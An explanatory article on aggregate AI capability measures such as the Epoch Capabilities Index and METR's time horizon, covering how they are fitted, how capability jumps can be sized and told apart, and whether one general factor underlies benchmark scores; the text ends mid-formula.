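# Single measures of AI capability and the risk of sudden jumps

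## What is a single measure of AI capability, and what counts as a jump?

A single measure of AI capability is one number that summarises how well an AI model does across many tasks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on dozens of tests. Another is the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters plot such numbers against time, fit a line and extend it into the future. The reliability of that line depends on what goes into the number and whether the number is liable to jump.

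Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this training. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The label is a little loose because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out, several changes arrived within the same few months, including more computation spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

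Measuring what AI models can do requires testing them. Training compute is a single number with no ceiling, but it measures what goes into a model, and the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold annually. On that estimate, two years of software progress have the same effect as a 36-fold increase in compute.

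### Why benchmarks run out

Researchers usually measure AI capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score models, mostly as a percentage of correct answers. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%, which is called saturation. It also can't distinguish between models that all score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score very high on WinoGrande, an old and easy test. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. A benchmark is informative only while models score between these extremes, and they pass through that range quickly.

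Researchers have not always agreed on what saturation means. It could mean that models have reached human level, that they have hit a fixed ceiling (which can be below 100% if the questions contain errors), or that the differences between the best models are too small to distinguish from noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) defines it as the loss of a benchmark's ability to reliably separate the top models, and computes an index of it for 60 benchmarks. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. The rate was not much lower for newer benchmarks, at 42.9% for those under two years old compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

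Harder questions keep a benchmark useful for longer, though not for as long as one might hope. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues counted Tier 4, the top tier of FrontierMath, among the most challenging benchmarks they had, and estimated that such tests were still well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score on Tier 4 as 98%.

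Developers tend to stop reporting scores on a benchmark once it saturates. Several models passed 90% on MMLU, an exam with questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and developers began to leave it out of their results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it notes that a developer can omit a test for other reasons, such as cost. The replacement benchmark has its own scale. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. There is no obvious way to convert those points into MMLU points, so the record of ten years of progress consists of many short series in different units.

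A single measure is meant to solve this problem. Epoch AI describes the ECI as a way to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. It resembles a chess rating, which can rank two players who have never met because each has played others in the same pool.

### One line for many abilities

"Capability" covers many skills, such as writing code, proving theorems and reading images, and a model that leads in one may trail in another. In an autumn 2026 fit of the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the result down by field. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Fable 5.1. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

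Ho and colleagues, who built the method behind the index, say that a single number cannot cleanly capture what models can do. They used one anyway, for simplicity, to see whether even the crudest version would be informative.

The frontier trend is the line through the models that set a new best score when they were released. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the thirteen reasoning models that had done so, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The thirteen models came from three competing companies and span about 26 points, yet none lies more than 2.2 points from the line. Some of that closeness is automatic, since the line was fitted to these same models. Even so, the frontier score has risen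 about as regularly as anything in the field, so people are tempted to extrapolate it, although its own designers regard the measure as a simplification.

### Three things that people call a jump

A *level jump* is a one-off rise well above the frontier trend. Progress then continues at the old pace from a higher starting point.

A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate at which the measure rises. It can happen without any single model standing out. It can also coincide with a shift in level. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their predecessors, it allowed for a shift in level and a change in slope separately, and found both on three of the four measures it examined.

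A *threshold effect* is a large change in what a system can do or cause, produced by a small change in the underlying number, so the measure itself need not jump. This distinction was part of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Sceptics pointed to benchmark results that followed a straight line. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, replied that "straight lines on graphs don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees something similar in AI research, where in his reading a moderate rise in the ECI greatly increased the amount of useful research work that models could do.

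*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a small increase in the length of tasks AI can finish could bring a large jump in what it can do. A one-hour programming task is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a project of many months is mostly a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. The step from 60 hours to 80 would look unremarkable on a chart. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a feel for the whole that a task list doesn't capture, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

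### Sizing a level jump in months

"Seven points above the trend" means little to anyone who does not live with the index. Dividing by the trend's own pace turns it into time:

months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend's value on the release date) ÷ (points per year)

On a trend of 14 points a year, a model 7 points above the line is 12 × 7 ÷ 14 = 6 months ahead, meaning that the trend would have reached the same score 6 months later. At the slower pace of the non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the same 7 points would be a 14-month lead. The line should be fitted only to earlier models, because including the new model would pull the line towards its score and make its lead look smaller.

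Two scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 illustrate ordinary variation around the line. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.7 when the line stood at 160.1, which puts it about six weeks ahead. Setting a record does not by itself count as a jump. GPT-5.3 Codex set one in February 2026 with 156.2, but the line was already at 157.1, so the model was about three weeks behind.

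Whether a model counts as a jump depends on how far above the trend line it scores. Epoch AI draws a band around the line in which it expects the next frontier model to fall with 90% probability. For late April 2026, the top of the band was 164.8, so a model had to be more than about four months ahead of the line to land above it. The scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a range equal to five months of progress. Estimates of real jumps are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead on an index of hacking skill, with an interval of 3 to 13 months.

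An invented example shows how the kinds of jump differ. An index rises 14 points a year, and a new frontier model appears every six months. In the second July, a jump of some kind occurs.

| Release | Old trend | With a level jump | With a slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| July, year 1 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| January, year 2 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| July, year 2 | 151 | 158 | 158 |
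| January, year 3 | 158 | 165 | 172 |
| July, year 3 | 165 | 172 | 186 |

The series with the level jump gains 14 points instead of 7 in July of year 2, which puts it six months ahead of the old trend. It is still six months ahead a year later, so its slope has not changed. Suppose that a company can leave some job to a model without supervision only once the index passes 170. The jump in year 2 from 144 to 158 does not let the company hand over that job, because both scores are below 170. The company hands it over in July of year 3, when an ordinary 7-point step takes the index past 170. In this series, the level jump and the threshold effect each occur without the other.

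In the last column the pace has doubled, and the lead grows from six months to twelve and then eighteen. But in July of year 2 both series are at 158, so we can't tell a level jump from a slope change from the index until later models have been scored.

Analysts have repeatedly struggled to tell whether results above a trend mark the start of a faster one. When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) cautioned in *The Epoch Brief* that it was just one data point. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty with the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could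 not say whether they marked a new, faster one.

### What rests on the trend

AISI tracks that rate to help governments prepare, but preparing this way means assuming that the next model will fall near the trend line. Forecasts rely on the same assumption more openly. Ho and colleagues call their three-year projection naive because it extends the trend without accounting for what drives it.

Such forecasts can go out of date quickly, as Cotra's did. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at roughly 12 hours. By early March she expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. METR's task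 set was already close to saturation, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An aggregate measure outlasts any one benchmark, but it still needs tasks that the best models fail.

Sensible precautions in safety testing depend on the kind of jump. Suppose a developer finds that its model is safely short of a dangerous ability and plans to test again after six months' worth of progress on the trend. A level jump equal to six months of progress uses up that margin in a single release, so the developer would want a wider margin or a full test of every new model before release. If the slope doubles instead, the margin lasts three months, so scheduled tests have to be more frequent.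 Neither change is enough for a threshold effect, because the model can acquire the ability while its score stays exactly on the trend. The developer would have to test for the ability itself.

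## How are many test results combined into one number?

The obvious way to combine test results is to average them, which works if every model has taken every test. AI models have not all taken the same tests, partly because testers stop using benchmarks that have saturated. In 2025, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible.

An invented example shows what averaging does to a table with gaps:

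| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | not tested | 70% |
| Middle | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| New | not tested | 50% | 50% |

Middle beat Old on the easy test, and New beat Middle on the hard one, so New is presumably the best of the three. But New has the lowest average score because it took only the hard test. A sensible summary has to account for how hard each test is, which nobody knows in advance. The ECI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, from the same table of scores.

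### The formula

The ECI assumes that one equation links every model to every benchmark:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

*Capability* is the model's ECI score, which Epoch AI publishes. *Difficulty* is a number for the benchmark on the same scale. The *benchmark slope* is how fast the expected score rises with capability. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is σ(0), or 50%.

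Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve for its simplicity. They assumed that a score rises roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that every model scores 0% or so easy that every model scores 100%. The logistic function, which is the S-curve they used, smooths the bends where the score levels off at those two extremes.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

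| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from running the formula backwards. If a model's expected score is p, then

capability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)) ÷ slope

For p = 80% the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39, and for p = 20% it is −1.39, a difference of 2.77. Dividing this by 0.08 for WeirdML gives 35 points, and dividing it by 0.21 for ARC-AGI gives 13 points. At the recent frontier pace of about 14 points a year, the best models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would therefore see much faster progress than someone who watched only WeirdML, even though the underlying capability had risen at the same steady rate.

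A steep benchmark is good at separating models that are close to its difficulty. It also saturates sooner.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

The formula is enough to fix the invented table. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 100.

Old scored 70% on the easy test. Running the formula backwards puts Old 8.5 points above that test, at 108.5. Middle scored 95% on the easy test, which puts it 29.4 points above, at 129.4. Middle also scored 20% on the hard test, so the hard test is 13.9 points above Middle, at 143.3. New scored 50% on the hard test, which puts it level with that test, also at 143.3. New is therefore about 35 points ahead of Old, although they never took the same test.

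The comparison depends on Middle's scores, so any errors in them affect it too. If Middle had scored 30% on the hard test instead of 20%, the test would look easier and New would drop by more than five points, even though New's own results hadn't changed. An odd result from one model matters less when many models link each pair of benchmarks. That is partly why Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

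Real slopes are unknown too, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together make the predicted scores agree best with the observed ones. This works well for a benchmark on which models have scored low, middling and high, because those scores show the shape of the curve. It works badly for a new and very hard benchmark. If the best model scores 2%, a slope of 0.08 puts the benchmark 49 points above that model, but a slope of 0.21 puts it only 19 points above. Until some model does reasonably well, there is little evidence for one slope over the other. Ho and colleagues suspected that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were somewhat too high for this reason.

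Epoch AI did not use release dates or training compute to fit the scores, so the steadiness of the frontier trend is not built into them by assumption.

### Why GPT-5 is 150

In the invented example, the easy test's difficulty of 100 was arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large one point is.

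Somebody has to fix both by convention. Ho and colleagues gave the easy benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and on that scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI pins down two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If c is a model's capability on the raw scale, its published score is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

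The index resembles the Celsius scale, which is anchored to the freezing and boiling points of water. Ratios between scores are not meaningful on either scale, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are meant to be comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though whether the index is such an interval scale is open to dispute.

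Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, new results for one model can shift the scores of others. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in one autumn 2026 fit, while Bogaart and colleagues reported 169 in November. Such a difference between fits is not evidence that the model improved.

### A method from school exams

The formula is much older than AI benchmarks and comes from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the version with two parameters per question, the probability that a student answers correctly is σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)). Testers usually call the slope discrimination, because when it is steep, students just above the question's difficulty are much more likely to answer correctly than students just below it.

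Exam boards know which questions each student got right, but the ECI uses only a model's average score on each benchmark, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter as a single percentage. Ho and colleagues wanted results for individual questions, but nobody has published them for many benchmarks, and using averages let them cover a wider range of tests over a longer period.

Because of this shortcut, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would give its questions about double the weight in the fit, even though no answers had changed. The weight of mathematics in the index, for example, depends partly on how many separate mathematics benchmarks people happen to have published.

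### What goes into the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, as it stood in September 2026, lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, all released in 2023 or later. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, rely on scores reported by developers, who may publish only flattering results. The main protection against this is that Epoch AI and the outside leaderboards publish their results no matter how well a model does.

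Epoch AI adjusts the raw percentages before combining them. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options gets 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make guessing count as zero. It also adjusts for the highest score a model could properly earn, which was 57% on the first version of FrontierMath because 43% of the problems in its lower tiers had errors. A raw score of 40% there therefore counts as about 70%.

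If testers have run a model several times on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI takes the highest result. The index therefore describes what a model can do at its best settings, which may be slower and more expensive than those most people use.

### The 2025 fit and the 2026 fit

Ho and colleagues fitted their 2025 version by least squares. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. A mild penalty discouraged extreme values. The calculation took a few seconds.

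The fit produced one best set of numbers and only a rough idea of their uncertainty. To draw an error bar for a model, Ho and colleagues moved that model's capability score away from its best value until the total error had grown by 5%. Longer bars mark scores that the data constrain less. But the 5% threshold is a choice, and the bar doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside it.

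In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of numbers instead of a single best set. The curve and the two anchor models stayed the same. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

By default, the program draws 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and more probable sets appear more often. A model's published score is its average capability over all the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. If the assumptions of the fit are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies in that range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because every draw places them at 130 and 150 respectively. The interval for any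 other model describes its position relative to those two.

The probability that one model is more capable than another is then the share of draws in which it is ahead. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A leaderboard would only show Astra above both. The change of method shifted the scores themselves by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

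The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a surprising score on a noisy benchmark changes a model's estimated capability less than the same surprise on a reliable one. The fit assumes that scores vary less near the maximum score, where they have less room to do so. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, the fit assumes they miss by 6 points when the expected score is 90%.

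Epoch AI also changed the rule for including a model. Previously, a model needed scores on four benchmarks. Now at least four of its scores must lie between 10% and 90% after the rescaling. Four scores of 99% would show that a model is well beyond those tests but give little indication of how far. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

The probability distribution behind this method does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of cut-off affects how much capability a perfect score implies. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 46 points. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

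### METR's time horizon

The ECI has to infer difficulty from the models' own results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) instead bases difficulty on how long skilled people took to complete each of its software engineering and research tasks. A task that takes a person four hours counts as a four-hour task, however quickly a model finishes it.

METR then has a model attempt all the tasks and fits an S-curve to its successes and failures:

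expected success rate = σ(slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length))

The logarithm makes each doubling of task length an equal step, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 4 hours to 8. When the task length equals the time horizon, the bracket is zero and the expected success rate is 50%. METR also reads the curve at 80%, which gives a shorter task length because the model has to succeed more often.

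*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, which were a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% length is about five and a half times the 80% length, and the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the expected success rate falls to 20% at about five and a half times the 50% length, or 12 and a half hours. The expected success rate on an eight-hour task is about 26%.

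Models can rank differently at the two levels because each model's curve has its own slope. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 held the record at 50% with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 with 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record of 20 minutes, ahead of Grok 4. So o3 was more dependable on short tasks, even though Grok 4 could do longer ones half the time. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised would care more about the ranking at 80%.

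The equation for the time horizon has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task length in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty in minutes and hours, so its scale is easy to understand and needs no anchor models. METR also fits a separate slope for each model, whereas the ECI fits one for each benchmark.

### The trouble with timing people

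Timing people on tasks is expensive, especially for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated the human times for the other 26. The long tasks best separate the strongest models, so comparisons among those models depend on the least reliable timings.

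Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while an early version of GPT-4 had its time horizon fall by 57%. METR judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve, which shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks used.

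Those intervals treat the human times as exact. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, as one would expect if tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. METR may, for instance, have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

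METR has kept adding tasks to the collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Since the ECI and the time horizon share a formula, researchers can combine the two approaches. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates task difficulty from AI models' results, as in IRT, and then ties that scale to known human times to predict how long a person would need for tasks that nobody has timed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses IRT to check whether difficulty for AI rises by an equal step with each doubling of human time. Difficulty mostly follows this pattern, but it hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them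 about 30.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the September 2026 index, so a small part of any agreement between the two measures comes from this overlap.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use an S-curve too, with an opponent in place of a test:

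expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and two players with equal ratings should score 50% each. As with the ECI, only differences between ratings matter, and there is no maximum. The curve relating rating difference to expected score has the same slope for every pair of players, whereas the ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark.

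For AI models, the best-known ratings of this kind come from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. These ratings never saturate, because a better model can always win more votes. But they need a constant supply of voters, whereas the ECI reuses existing scores. They also measure which answer people prefer, and voters may well prefer a wrong answer if it is better written.

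Elo ratings also aren't tied to specific tasks. If one model is rated 100 points above another, people should prefer its answers about 64% of the time, whether both models can write a working program or neither can. An ECI score comes with the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks, so a reader can look up which tests a model with that score should pass.

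## Why does one number predict so much if many abilities lie behind it?

The ECI gives each model one capability score, which predicts results in mathematics, programming and image reading fairly well. It would predict them poorly if these skills varied independently. This may be because language models have a single underlying ability that affects every test result, or because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time, so the scores rise together. Past scores would look much the same in either case, but the difference matters for forecasting a skill that developers stop training or never train.

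### How well one number predicts

Two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 1 if they put models in the same order, and of 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

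Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability score could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.85. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 of 38 benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model, even though METR's tasks are largely about software.

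Simple tests can also predict results on much more complicated ones. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation used in training it. Researchers normally have to train the same kind of model at several sizes to find one, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing public models instead. They took 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes, and condensed their scores on eight standard benchmarks into a few capability measures. Two relationships then link compute to performance on a harder task:

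capability = family's efficiency × log(training compute) + constant

expected score on the harder task = σ(weighted sum of capabilities + constant)

Within each family, the main capability measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. All the families share the second equation, so scores from one developer's models help predict those of another's. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which require a model to take many steps towards a goal.

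### One factor, three or eight

Correlations compare benchmarks two at a time, while principal component analysis analyzes them all together. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it separates the variation that several tests share from the variation specific to one test. Statisticians call a dimension a general factor if it accounts for much of the variation and every test score rises with it.

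Researchers have applied these methods to language models several times and reported quite different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) expected four groups of abilities below a general factor, but found the general factor and only one smaller group, which combined knowledge and reading. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for intelligence tests in people.

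Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores on ten widely used benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reported the same percentage for the first component of eight tests in Danish. Meanwhile, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, identified eight separate skills, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

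Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) analysed the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

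| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions reported | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | nearly 80% for the first, about 97% together |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | 85% target |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

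Part of the disagreement comes from the rules used to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variance than one average test, and also aimed to explain 85% of the total variance. If all 44 tasks correlated equally, the correlation would have to be about 0.85 for one factor to reach that target. Haznitrama and colleagues kept a factor only if it was larger than the factors in random data of the same shape, and just one passed. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, but they say eight is not the only correct number.

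The same data can also support two descriptions. Burnell's three factors correlate with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a model that is good at reasoning tends to be good at comprehension too. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must account for at least

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variance. Burnell and colleagues had 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, which gives about 58%. Their three factors therefore don't rule out a strong general dimension. They divide up much of the same variation in a way that is easier to interpret.

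The factors also depend on which models are studied. The ADeLe Team, who propose describing AI models by 18 abilities defined in advance, note that an ability shared by nearly every model in a sample cannot appear as a factor, because it explains none of the differences between them. The same goes for an ability that nearly every model lacks. If every model in a study spells perfectly, the analysis will not find a spelling factor, however much the tests depend on spelling. A study of 2022's models and a study of 2026's can therefore produce different factors even if both use the same tests.

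Analysts also can only find abilities that the tests cover. Ten of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests covered school mathematics, history and other knowledge, and none required spatial reasoning. Three of the knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. The number of factors depends on all these choices, so it is not a count of the abilities models have.

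### What psychologists made of the same pattern

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman (1904) reported this pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He attributed it to general intelligence, or g, which Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, describe as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly but gives rise to test scores.

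Spearman's argument relied on the pattern of the correlations as well as on their being positive. If every test depends on g and on something specific to that test, the correlation between two tests is the product of how strongly each depends on g. For example, if tests A, B and C have strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, A correlates with C at 0.72 and B with C at 0.48, a ratio of 1.5. With a test D of strength 0.5, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.30, and the ratio is again 1.5. Spearman called a table with this regularity a hierarchy and took it as proof of a general factor.

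Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced such a table with dice. Thomson and some students simulated ten tests taken by 36 boys. For each boy they threw 145 dice, and each test score was the total of a particular set of them. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. No die counted towards all ten tests, so there was no general factor.

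Two tests correlated because they shared some dice:

correlation = dice in common ÷ √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so the expected correlation was 5 ÷ √420, or 0.24. When Thomson applied Spearman's criterion to the actual throws, they "triumphantly" passed. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general intelligence from many overlapping smaller factors, not that general intelligence was a fiction.

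This idea later became known as the sampling theory of intelligence. In this theory, each test draws on a sample of basic processes, and any two samples overlap. The same could apply to language models. A coding problem and a physics problem may both require a model to read a long question, do arithmetic and give the answer in the right format, so progress in any of these would raise both scores.

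Abilities can also correlate because they help one another grow. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe a model of this process, called mutualism, which borrows its equations from ecology. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. If x is the level of a skill, the model is

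growth of skill i = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

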